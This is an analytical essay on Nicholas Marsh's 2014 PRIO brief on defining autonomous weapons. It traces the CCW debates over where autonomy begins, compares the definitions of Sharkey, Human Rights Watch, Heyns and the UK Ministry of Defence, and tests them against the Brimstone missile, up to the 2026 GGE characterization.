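# Nicholas Marsh's 2014 PRIO Policy Brief on Defining Autonomous Weapons

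## The brief and the United Nations talks of 2014

*Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (2014) is a four-page policy brief by Nicholas Marsh, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Marsh addressed it to people who wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, meaning, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. His main claim was that the definitions campaigners were using already covered some weapons in service, including the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. If Marsh was right, a ban on future weapons would also ban weapons that armed forces already owned, and campaigners would have to decide whether they wanted that.

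Governments were due to hold their first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and Marsh expected much of the argument to be about what a prohibition would cover.

### The Campaign and the Convention

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and others formed it in late 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014), and began their public work in April 2013. They wanted a treaty to ban the development, production and deployment of fully autonomous weapons before any state had them. Some of the people involved had campaigned against weapons before. At a conference in London that April, Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative recalled that the campaign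 against landmines had held its first conference there twenty years earlier (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013).

Governments quickly took up the subject. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons and presented a report on them to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Twenty countries responded. Several, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, wanted a different body to take up the matter, as the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, recounts in *Report on Activities* (2014).

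The 2014 talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 framework treaty to which member states add protocols prohibiting or restricting particular weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. In 1995 they added a protocol that banned blinding lasers before those came into use, and campaigners saw it as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons. The CCW also appealed to campaigners because its members included all five permanent members of the Security Council, along with Israel and South Korea, which Human Rights Watch counted among the main developers of autonomous weapons.

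CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a proposal. A government worried that a definition of autonomous weapons might cover a missile in its own arsenal can block it by withholding agreement, even if it loses the argument about where autonomy begins.

On 15 November 2013 the members adopted a short mandate without objection. The chair would convene a four-day informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and then report, on the chair's own responsibility, to the next annual meeting. The mandate did not define those systems, and the word "emerging" left it unclear whether the subject included weapons already in service.

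### From a breakfast seminar to a policy brief

Marsh specialized in the arms trade. He had worked at PRIO since 2001 on how people make, sell, use and govern weapons, and his research at the time dealt with small arms and armed groups in civil wars. PRIO, founded in 1959, is an independent non-profit institute for research on peace and conflict.

The brief grew out of remarks that Marsh made at a breakfast seminar at PRIO on 29 January 2014. The Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies ran the event with two of PRIO's research groups, and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a senior researcher at PRIO, chaired it. The other panellists were Alexander Harang, director of the peace organisation Fredslaget; Christian Holmboe Ruge, director of the humanitarian disarmament programme at the institute ILPI; and Simon O'Connor, a legal adviser at the Norwegian Red Cross. In its announcement, PRIO asked the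 panellists how the Campaign stood, whether the May meeting was a suitable place to start negotiations on a ban, whether the CCW was relevant at all to prohibiting such technology, and what Norway's policy was.

The brief is mostly about scope, meaning which weapons a treaty would cover, a problem Marsh took from the seminar. He does not assess the CCW as a forum, and Norway enters his argument only as the home of Kongsberg, whose anti-ship missile is one of his examples. He published the brief through the Critical Humanitarian Technology Project, whose researchers studied how new technologies influence humanitarian action and hoped to inform Norwegian policy in that field. Sandvik commented on a draft, and Maral Mirshahi, a project assistant at PRIO, edited the text. Marsh announced the brief on 4 April 2014, less than six weeks before the Geneva meeting, in a short post titled *Issues for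 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2014). There he repeated that the Campaign had to deal with scope to get beyond its start-up phase.

### What Marsh and his colleagues added in May

Marsh wrote about the subject twice more in the days before the meeting, both times with co-authors. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Marsh and Sandvik 2014) came first. The Belgian think tank Security & Defense Agenda published it on 9 May, and on 12 May it appeared on PRIO's site and, in Norwegian, on Ytring, the opinion pages of the broadcaster NRK. Marsh and Sandvik placed the meeting on "the lowest rung of the UN ladder", but thought it might start a process leading to new law.

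In the brief, Marsh discusses a ban, wide or narrow. In their post, he and Sandvik also consider rules on the circumstances in which armed forces may use autonomous weapons, much as the Geneva Conventions govern the use of other arms. They see a practical problem with such rules, because a treaty can take many years to negotiate and new inventions could overtake detailed regulations in the meantime. In their view, a simple prohibition would be least affected by the pace of change.

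They also examined the ethics more closely. The Campaign's usual example was a robot that cannot tell an advancing soldier from a surrendering one, but Marsh and Sandvik thought the technology was heading towards missiles that choose a target within a small area during a flight of a few seconds. Such software picks its target in a fraction of a second and routinely destroys itself in the attack, so philosophers' theories based on the dilemmas of human soldiers fit it badly. Finally, they added a warning that well-funded military and industrial interests might join the debate once a ban looked likely, because machines need no pay or pensions and contracts for them could be worth billions.

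The second piece, *The Struggle to Ban Killer Robots* (2014), by Sandvik, Marsh and Mirshahi, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Much of it repeats the brief, in places word for word, including the points that machine decision-making lies on a continuum, that the choice of threshold will be contentious, and that governments will need reassurance that they can keep what they consider essential. The new material concerns law and persuasion. Sandvik and colleagues argued that a ban would be useful whether or not autonomous weapons are already unlawful. If the weapons are lawful, their opponents need a ban to change that, and if they are unlawful, a ban would end the discussion. They also listed the replies that campaigners should expect, which were that the technology is already on its way, that nobody can define the boundary between automated and autonomous processes, or that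 states should regulate use and leave the technology alone. In the reply about definitions, the Campaign's opponents would be using a problem that Marsh himself had raised. Sandvik and colleagues advised campaigners to argue from broad ethical principles while keeping the objective narrow.

Neither piece names the Brimstone or any other weapon in service. Readers of the *Bulletin* therefore read about a general worry over thresholds but had to go to the brief for the evidence behind it.

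### What the delegates said about definitions

Delegates from 87 countries came to Geneva, and UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance. Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the meeting. On the first day, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put six questions to delegates. The first, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), was what the scope of the discussions should be.

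In March, before the United Nations talks, the ICRC held a meeting with experts from 21 states, for which it defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can independently select and attack targets. Some weapons already in use met this definition, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), although they tended to be defensive weapons in fixed positions, used against vehicles and other objects in simple surroundings. This is close to Marsh's claim about existing weapons, but the ICRC had far more standing among the diplomats. In May the ICRC's delegates added that no clear line separates automated from autonomous weapons, and proposed that states look instead at the "critical functions" of finding, tracking, selecting and attacking a target.

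Several large military powers preferred to exclude existing weapons from the discussions. By Wareham's account, the British delegation understood the talks not to concern existing systems, the Russian delegation said much the same, and the American delegation said it had come to discuss future technology. Limiting the subject to future weapons was one way to avoid the difficulty in the brief, because it excluded the Brimstone missile whatever its capabilities. But this limit provided no test for classifying new missiles, and delegations did not agree on what the test should be.

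The French took autonomy to imply that a weapon had no human supervision, acted unpredictably and could adapt to a changing environment, probably through software that learns. The Dutch delegation described the central issue as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human supervision or intervention. A missile that compares radar echoes with a stored pattern does not learn, so it would not fit the French description, but it might well fit the Dutch one.

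Other delegations doubted that it was time to define anything. The Americans thought it "imprudent if not impossible" to do so, and saw no clear dividing lines on the spectrum of autonomy. The Canadians called the definition subjective. Sweden's delegation accepted that there is a threshold beyond which a weapon counts as autonomous but found it hard to locate because autonomy "exists on a continuum", according to *Humanitarian arms control*, Vincent Boulanin and Lina Grip's survey of the year's talks. Marsh uses nearly the same phrase, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because the idea was common in the debate by then and Boulanin and Grip trace the phrase only to the Swedish statement. Accounts of Austria's position conflict. Boulanin and Grip list it with Germany among the states that hoped for a fuller definition, while Wareham reports that the Austrian delegation called common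 definitions premature.

Some delegates complained about the consequences of having no definition. China's representatives said it was difficult to review weapons when nobody knew what was to be reviewed. The Spanish delegation said a moratorium would be premature until states had agreed on what it would cover. A Czech delegate wondered whether anyone knew what they wanted to regulate, limit or ban. Marsh had correctly forecast an argument over scope.

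Marsh had not predicted where most of the agreement would lie. Many delegations spoke in favour of "meaningful human control", a standard proposed by Article 36, a British organisation within the Campaign, which requires people to keep real control over each attack. Wareham calls it the meeting's main point of common ground. Marsh does not use the term in the brief, where he compares definitions by what the machine can do, and the new standard shifted attention to what the person does. But the Indian delegation found the concept vague, Pakistan's would not accept it as a substitute for a ban, and the American delegation thought it failed to capture the full range of human activity in developing and using a weapon.

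Norway's *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), a statement of 13 May and the delegation's first public one on the subject, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that search for, identify and attack targets, including people, without a human operator intervening and without meaningful human control. The delegation said that some highly automatic weapons were already in use, but within limits of space and time so tight that people kept meaningful control of them, and it did not intend to discuss those weapons. (Wareham's summary has Norway saying that control over such weapons is "limited", which is nearly the opposite.) On this approach, a missile could choose its own target and still fall outside the discussion if its operators had confined it tightly enough. The delegation did not say how tight the limits had to be, and it named no weapons. The statement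 partly answered the seminar's question about Norwegian policy, though nothing in it refers to the seminar or the brief.

The meeting settled none of this, and its only product was a four-page report for which the chair, Simon-Michel, was solely responsible. According to Wareham's summary of the report, he noted that most delegations thought it too early to try to agree on a definition. He recorded the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention as a key element of autonomy, and noted that some delegations wanted measurable criteria, such as how well a system perceives its environment. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who had chaired the technical sessions, told the meeting that there was no generally accepted definition of an autonomous system and no agreed line between "autonomous" and "automated". Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan still called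 for a ban.

In November 2014 the member states agreed to hold another informal meeting, lasting five days, in April 2015. The Campaign had asked them to move to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, but they did not. Russia's delegation doubted that the talks should continue at all. According to Boulanin and Grip, India's delegation again pointed out that states had yet to agree on the key terms.

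## Where full autonomy begins: the competing definitions

The delegates in Geneva could not agree on a definition, for reasons Marsh had already given. He wrote that machine decision-making lies on a continuum, with a grey area of partly autonomous systems, and that there is no consensus on what counts as fully autonomous.

Missiles vary in how far they select their own targets. One that flies to preset coordinates makes no choice of target. Another compares radar echoes with a stored target profile and attacks something that matches, which is a limited choice. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, makes the same kind of choice over more ground and more time. Software that kept revising its own target profile after launch would be more autonomous still. Engineers can describe all these differences, but they cannot determine from them where a ban should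 start. The choice of threshold also decides which weapons armed forces may keep, so Marsh expected the discussion to be "both technical and intensely pragmatic".

Even if autonomy is a continuum, some thresholds can be better than others. Legislators also set speed limits and ages of adulthood on continuous scales, and some of their choices serve the purpose better than others. The word "continuum" also suggests a single scale, but weapons differ in several ways. A landmine explodes without any human decision at that moment, yet it has practically no intelligence. It is highly autonomous if autonomy means acting alone, but hardly autonomous if it means understanding. Much of the dispute over definitions is about which of these qualities to measure.

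### Four definitions, element by element

Marsh compares four definitions. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, published one in 2012. Human Rights Watch published another that year in its report *Losing Humanity*. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, included a third in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The fourth is the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of an "autonomous system", from a 2011 document on unmanned aircraft. The table shows the wording Marsh gives for each.

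| | Sharkey (2012) | Human Rights Watch (2012) | Heyns (2013) | UK Ministry of Defence (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine does | Moves, selects targets and fires | Selects targets and delivers force | Selects and engages targets | Acts to bring about a desired state |
| What people do | No supervision | No input or interaction | No further intervention after activation | Give "higher level intent and direction" |
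| Movement | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied by a comparison with manned aircraft |
| Surroundings | Open and unstructured | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The system must perceive them |
| Understanding | Processes sensor data | Not mentioned | Makes a "choice" of target and of lethal force | Equal to a human's |

The British definition depends on how well a machine understands its situation, while the others depend on which tasks the machine performs alone. The British definition also does not mention weapons, targets or force. The Ministry would count a cargo aircraft with human-level understanding as autonomous, but not a gun that fired at everybody it detected.

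The remaining definitions also differ. Read literally, the Human Rights Watch phrase "without any human input or interaction" covers almost nothing, because someone has to program a weapon and switch it on. *Losing Humanity* used "fully autonomous weapon" more broadly, to include weapons whose human supervisors have almost no control. Heyns avoided the problem of literal reading with the words "once activated" and "further intervention", which allow a weapon to count as autonomous however much work people do before activation.

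Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of autonomous weapons to the US Department of Defense in 2012. Heyns's main sentence is nearly identical to the Department's, so critics of these weapons had adopted a definition written by one of the armed forces they hoped to restrain.

Marsh claims that the definitions of Sharkey, Human Rights Watch and Heyns all describe a lethal machine that can "autonomously move around the battlefield and select a target". In the wording he quotes, only Sharkey's mentions movement. The slip is understandable, since Human Rights Watch also referred to Sharkey's definition later in its report, and Heyns wrote of "robots", which most people imagine moving about. But the difference affects which real weapons count as autonomous. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coordinates Stop Killer Robots, told a House of Lords inquiry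 that sentry guns on the Korean border can target people autonomously, although their operators do not use them that way (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A gun fixed in place and set to that mode would be an autonomous weapon for Heyns and Human Rights Watch, but not under Sharkey's 2012 definition. The mistake does not affect Marsh's main example, the Brimstone, because a missile moves.

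Sharkey later dropped the requirement. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he preferred a simpler definition, which he credited to the United States, under which an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select targets and kill them without further human supervision. He still wanted to set apart defensive systems that "sense and react to military objects", such as the Phalanx naval gun and Israel's Iron Dome, and he treated loitering munitions as a borderline case, calling them a "cusp weapon".

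Sharkey, Human Rights Watch and Heyns all rely on the verb "select", which raises a further problem. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. If selection includes choosing the type, the operator and the machine share the task. If it means only finding the particular vehicle, the machine does it alone, but the definition leaves out the operator's contribution. Sari notes that in military doctrine selection is a long process in which staff repeatedly narrow a list of candidates, and he would rather ask how operator and system divide that work. This seems right, and it makes Marsh's continuum harder to avoid, because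 selection, which was supposed to mark the threshold, is itself a matter of degree.

### Sharkey's objection and Marsh's paradox

Marsh reports two objections that Sharkey made to the British definition. First, the technology for human-like cognition does not exist and is very unlikely to exist in the foreseeable future. Second, a machine with abilities far below human cognition can have sole responsibility for choosing targets and using weapons. The Ministry of Defence could therefore field a machine that moved, found targets and fired at them, and still deny that it was autonomous on the grounds that it lacked some aspect of human thought.

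The Ministry was defining terms for a document on unmanned aircraft, not drafting a treaty. Sharkey objects to what would happen if diplomats used its definition in a treaty.

Marsh adds a paradox of his own. Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. A key reason for banning autonomous weapons is that machines cannot make the ethical and contextual judgements that humans can.
2. Under the British definition, a machine is autonomous only if it understands situations as well as a human does.
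3. A machine with that level of understanding could presumably make those judgements.
4. So a ban that used the British definition would cover only machines to which the reason for the ban does not apply, and would spare the machines to which it does.

The step from understanding to judgement is the weakest, and Marsh hedges it with "presumably". Human soldiers understand what a surrender is, and some have shot prisoners anyway. A machine might likewise recognise a white flag and still fire. Critics could object that such a machine is untrustworthy, but the usual objection, that a machine cannot tell who is surrendering, would no longer apply.

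Marsh calls incapacity "a key motivation" for the Campaign, but some of its other motivations do not depend on what machines cannot do. Moyes told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that there is "something fundamentally dehumanising" about reducing people to data points and processing them for death with no human engaged in the decision. Part of that objection might not apply to a machine with human-level understanding, which would presumably see more than data points, but there would still be no human involved in the decision. Heyns had made a similar case in 2013, asking whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they could obey the laws of war and save lives overall. For anyone who accepts this objection, there is a good reason to ban the Ministry's hypothetical machines and no paradox in doing so.

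Accountability is less helpful. If a machine interprets its commander's intent and picks its own course of action, the commander may be unable to foresee what it will do, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. This seems to be a reason to worry more about sophisticated systems than simple ones, but governments can answer that the people involved remain responsible. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts that had taken over the CCW talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It pairs this principle with rules on chains of command and training, and does not use it to justify a general ban.

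When people turn a moral objection into a proposed law, they also tend to bring back the weapon's incapacity as a criterion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called these weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018, an objection that doesn't depend on how well they perform. Yet the treaty he asked for in 2023 would prohibit weapons that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with" international humanitarian law, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. On a literal reading, a weapon would have to meet both conditions to be prohibited, so the treaty would not cover one that could comply with the law.

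The paradox is therefore a problem for a government that justifies a ban by citing what machines cannot do and then adopts the British definition, but not for someone who objects on grounds of dignity. Sharkey's practical complaint applies to both, because a ban with so high a threshold would cover no existing weapon and probably none built in the next few decades.

### High thresholds after 2014

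Marsh warned campaigners about states that would support a ban but set the threshold for autonomy so high that the ban would not cover any robot they wanted to use themselves. China came close to this in 2018. That April, its delegation backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its position paper for the session listed five basic characteristics of such weapons: they would be lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, be impossible to stop once started, kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their environment in ways that exceeded human expectations.

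Hardly any general would want such a weapon. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, and armies have their own reasons to avoid a device they cannot switch off. A ban on these terms would restrict China very little. Marsh had expected governments to raise the threshold by demanding human-like intelligence, as Britain had, but China raised it by requiring several alarming traits at once.

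The warning fits Britain less exactly, because its governments have opposed a new treaty. The high threshold was still useful to them because it let them promise that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine left out the 2011 language about self-awareness but kept the requirement that a system understand "higher-level intent and direction". In 2018, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence complained that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

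The UK Ministry of Defence changed its position in 2022, in a policy published alongside the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The new policy rejected systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and dropped the language about command intent. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the removal of a "sci-fi-esque framing" that had drawn attention away from weapons close to production, but complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". This criticism is fair, because the 2011 definition at least made clear that the threshold was very high, while the 2022 threshold could be high or low depending on what the Ministry considers appropriate in a given context.

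At the Lords inquiry of 2023, Lord Grocott, a member of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, thought that states could not agree on autonomous weapons without a definition, and he pressed the witnesses to name an existing piece of equipment they would ban. Moyes offered a broad definition, covering any weapon whose sensors determine exactly when and where it applies force, but he did not want to ban everything it covered. He accepted missile defences, for instance. He doubted that any current weapon was clearly impossible to control, although he would ban the Korean sentry guns if anyone used them autonomously against people. For Marsh, the threshold of autonomy "would determine which systems are banned", whereas under Moyes's approach a weapon could be autonomous and still lawful.

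In its final report in December 2023, the committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in early 2024. British diplomats accepted one in Geneva in 2026, at least for the purposes of the CCW.

### Paragraph 25

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report with a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25. The main sentence, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes in full, has four elements:

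- The system is a combination of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together".
- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It does all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Of the definitions Marsh compared, Heyns's is the closest to the characterization in paragraph 25. Both are based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, and both refer to lethality. Neither requires movement, an open environment or human-like understanding. Paragraph 25 adds the task of identifying a target and lacks Heyns's "once activated", but the experts dealt separately with work done in advance. The characterization still covers a weapon if somebody has programmed a target profile into it, unless people have themselves chosen a specific target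 or group of targets.

The words "capable of" came out of a long argument. On 31 August China's delegation asked to limit the text to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. This was another, drastic way to raise the threshold, because a manufacturer can say that an anti-tank missile is designed to destroy tanks. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was designed to shoot down aircraft and then found to be extremely effective against tanks. The British and Irish delegations wanted the verb "can" in the sentence, and the Irish warned that without it readers might think the text was about design and intent. Israel's delegation preferred "to", as in components that operate together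 "to identify, select, and engage", according to the next day's United Nations transcript.

The definition based on capability prevailed. The United Nations transcript of the final day shows that, before the report was adopted, In den Bosch put on record that the characterization does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement. A weapon that could kill is therefore covered even when its operators use it only to wreck a truck. The reference to loss of life still narrows the text somewhat. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the draft "workable and principled" and asked states not to reduce its scope. Belgium's delegation feared that a test of lethality would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons.

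The threshold for machine intelligence is therefore low, much lower than the one Britain used in 2011 or China in 2018. One probable reason both could accept it is that crossing it has few consequences. Paragraph 25 is not a ban, and Turkey's delegation said, in the same United Nations transcript, that the elements in the report create no new legal obligations.

Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the text may now be too broad at a different point. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean components that a weapon needs to function. A military weather station might send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not be part of the weapon. The current wording, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire,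 with the roles changing during the battle, so nobody could say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The test is capability, so a sensor or computer might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari does not think breadth is necessarily a flaw, but doubts that the experts intended this result.

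In den Bosch had told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones and avoided a term that they might understand differently. The United Nations transcript of 1 September gives some support to Sari's view. South Africa's delegation welcomed "operate together" because it could cover functions that a weapon performs as part of "a broader set of systems and capabilities". Israel's delegation also welcomed it, because it addressed their concerns about the "potentially broad scope" of the earlier wording.

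## The Brimstone missile as a test case

Marsh tests definitions of autonomous weapons against the Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005. Its designers had planned for a Cold War battlefield. Marsh relies on a handbook in which the Royal Air Force called it a "fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon".

### How the missile finds a target

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, so the crew can turn to other tasks, such as escaping return fire. The Brimstone can also look for targets with a radar seeker, in these steps:

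1. Before launch, the crew can set a point short of which the missile will not search, so that it flies safely over friendly troops. They can also define a box and have the missile accept targets only inside it.
2. After launch, the missile flies to the target area without further instructions.
3. Once it may search, its radar scans whatever lies in its path.
4. Software compares each radar return with a target profile in the missile's memory and rejects those that do not match, such as returns from cars, buses and buildings.
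5. When a return matches, the missile homes in on that object and attacks it. If nothing matches, it goes on searching until it self-destructs.

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that the operator sets the altitude and a minimum flight time, and has to judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly forces are in the area. According to the survey, missiles fired together can coordinate to avoid hitting the same vehicle or to strike in a set order. The radar can reportedly distinguish an armoured vehicle from a bus, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that a bus parked beside a tank would stop the attack.

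The Royal Air Force's description of Brimstone as "fully autonomous" is weaker evidence than it looks. SIPRI points out that in missile terminology "autonomous" often means only that a missile finds a pre-assigned target by itself, and the diplomats in Geneva are debating a different sense of the word. Marsh's case therefore has to depend on steps 3 to 5, which support it better.

### Afghanistan, Libya and Ukraine

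British forces in Afghanistan had little use for Brimstone's radar search, which needs no human involvement after launch. According to Marsh, the rules of engagement there required a person to monitor each engagement until impact. The Ministry of Defence urgently commissioned an update that added a laser seeker, which guides the missile to a target a person has directly selected. The updated missile, Dual-Mode Brimstone, kept its radar.

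Marsh thinks this episode highlights the issues that the Campaign raised. It also shows a government insisting on human control without any treaty, because its commanders thought the conflict was too complicated for missiles to be used without that control. But rules of engagement apply to a particular operation, and British aircraft used the radar search over Libya while the war in Afghanistan continued. In the first reported use, which the Ministry announced on 16 September 2011, they fired a salvo of 24 missiles at a convoy and destroyed seven or eight vehicles. Marsh does not explain the ratio. The planners may have wanted several missiles for each vehicle, or some missiles may have missed or found no match.

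The Brimstone later appeared in the war in Ukraine. In *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, a *Telegraph* article on the website of the Royal United Services Institute, the air-power researcher Justin Bronk calls it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war up to that point. Soldiers assign it a "target grid", and it finds and destroys tanks or other vehicles there. Bronk's account fits Marsh's, but it describes what the missile can do rather than a particular attack, and the article reports only that experts "believe" Britain supplied the first variant.

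Marsh also mentions two anti-ship missiles, the Norwegian Joint Strike Missile and the Exocet MM40 Block 3. Such missiles often have ranges of more than 100 kilometres, so they have to search for the enemy ship, which will have moved by the time they arrive. Kongsberg advertises that the Joint Strike Missile can recognise a ship's class using a library of potential targets. MBDA advertises that the Exocet's radar can "discriminate and select targets at sea". Marsh acknowledges that these are manufacturers' claims and uses them only to show that the Brimstone is not unique. SIPRI partly disagrees, counting the Dual-Mode Brimstone as the only guided munition then in operation that could select targets. This seems to conflict with MBDA's advertisement, unless MBDA uses "select" in a weaker sense.

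### Does the Brimstone cross the threshold?

Marsh first writes that these capabilities "appear to place" the Brimstone within the definitions of the Campaign, Sharkey and Heyns. Later in the brief he argues without qualification that it crosses their threshold. The claim is stronger for some definitions than for others.

Brimstone fits Heyns's definition most easily. After a radar-guided launch, the missile selects a target and attacks it without further human intervention. Matching a radar return to a template can count as the "choice" in his definition, because he put the word in quotation marks and wrote in the same report that autonomy in robots does not mean anything like free will or moral agency. He also distinguished autonomous systems, which can function in open and changing surroundings, from automatic ones such as household appliances, which need a predictable setting. A battlefield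 is open and changing, although a small search box makes it somewhat more predictable.

Sharkey's definition fits Brimstone nearly as well. The missile moves, processes sensor data and selects a target without supervision. It does not "fire" in the ordinary sense, because it is itself the munition, but a definition that excluded it for this reason would also exclude every drone that dives into its target.

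The Human Rights Watch definition is the hardest to satisfy, because the target profile, the search box and the launch are all "human input". Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three categories, and the definition comes from the one for weapons with humans "out of the loop". The "in the loop" category covers robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The Brimstone seems a poor fit for that category. A defender of the missile could argue that the launch is such a command, but the category makes most sense if the person gives the command after the machine has found a target, and the Brimstone's crew give theirs before. The missile is therefore closer to "out of the loop", but only on a loose reading of "any human input". Marsh does not mention this difficulty.

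Nobody claims that the Brimstone meets the British definition, since it cannot understand intent. But the Ministry of Defence wrote in the same 2011 document, which set out its doctrine, that the missile "probably" achieves a degree of autonomous operation in certain environments, and a British government handbook had described it as fully autonomous. The government's descriptions of the missile were inconsistent with each other and with its own definition.

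### The objection that a person has already chosen the target

Marsh does not discuss the best objection to his claim, which was already in print in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines "semi-autonomous" weapons as those intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. This category includes many fire-and-forget missiles, even those that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that crews use tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are the ones they selected.

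The definition Marsh quotes from Heyns nearly repeats a sentence in the US Department of Defense's directive, but lacks the accompanying clause that excluded most homing missiles. The Department updated the directive in January 2023, and it still treats certain fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz (2015) developed the reasoning behind this in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One of their examples is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on a seeker that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, and the seeker corrected their aim. They did not release it into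 the open ocean to hunt for ships. If a seeker were enough to make a weapon autonomous, Scharre and Horowitz write, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly 75 years and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing".

They think the important difference is what the person decides. Someone who launches a homing missile has decided to attack a particular target or group, while someone who launches a loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy has decided only that it should destroy any enemy radar it finds over a wide area. The seekers may be equally sophisticated, but the Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew that fired one without knowing of a particular radar would probably waste it.

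One part of their argument starts from the assumption that autonomous weapons, however defined, generally do not exist yet. They infer from this that a definition covering many existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong". Marsh disputes the assumption, claiming that some do exist. If a definition accurately states what people object to, and a missile in service meets it, that could just as well be a reason to worry about the missile as to reject the definition.

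Scharre and Horowitz's distinction between decisions is much stronger, but it does not clearly make the Brimstone semi-autonomous. They do not mention the missile. SIPRI left guided munitions out of its dataset, partly because people normally assign their targets in advance, but it treats the Brimstone as an exception. The operator gives the missile an area and a type of target, not a specific target, and SIPRI compares it in this respect to a loitering weapon. By Scharre and Horowitz's own test, a Brimstone on such a mission is autonomous. They could reply that no crew would fire an expensive missile into an area without good reason to expect tanks there. That is surely true, but the crew would still not have selected the specific tanks to attack.

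Even when the crew have chosen a group of vehicles, the missile selects which one to hit. This hardly matters if every vehicle in a convoy is a tank, since the crew would be content with any of them. But if a civilian lorry has joined the convoy since they last looked, the driver's only protection is the missile's comparison of the radar return with its target profile.

Sari gives a legal account of this in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. He calls the last part individuation. A commander can establish that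 rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

All four parts of the duty can be complete before launch if a person selects the target, but if the weapon searches for a type of target, it has to complete the last part itself after launch. With a Brimstone using a search box, people have decided that tanks are lawful targets and stored a tank's profile, while the missile gathers the radar data and picks out the individual tank. Sari concludes that the duty remains unfinished at launch. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessment beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out, so it wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

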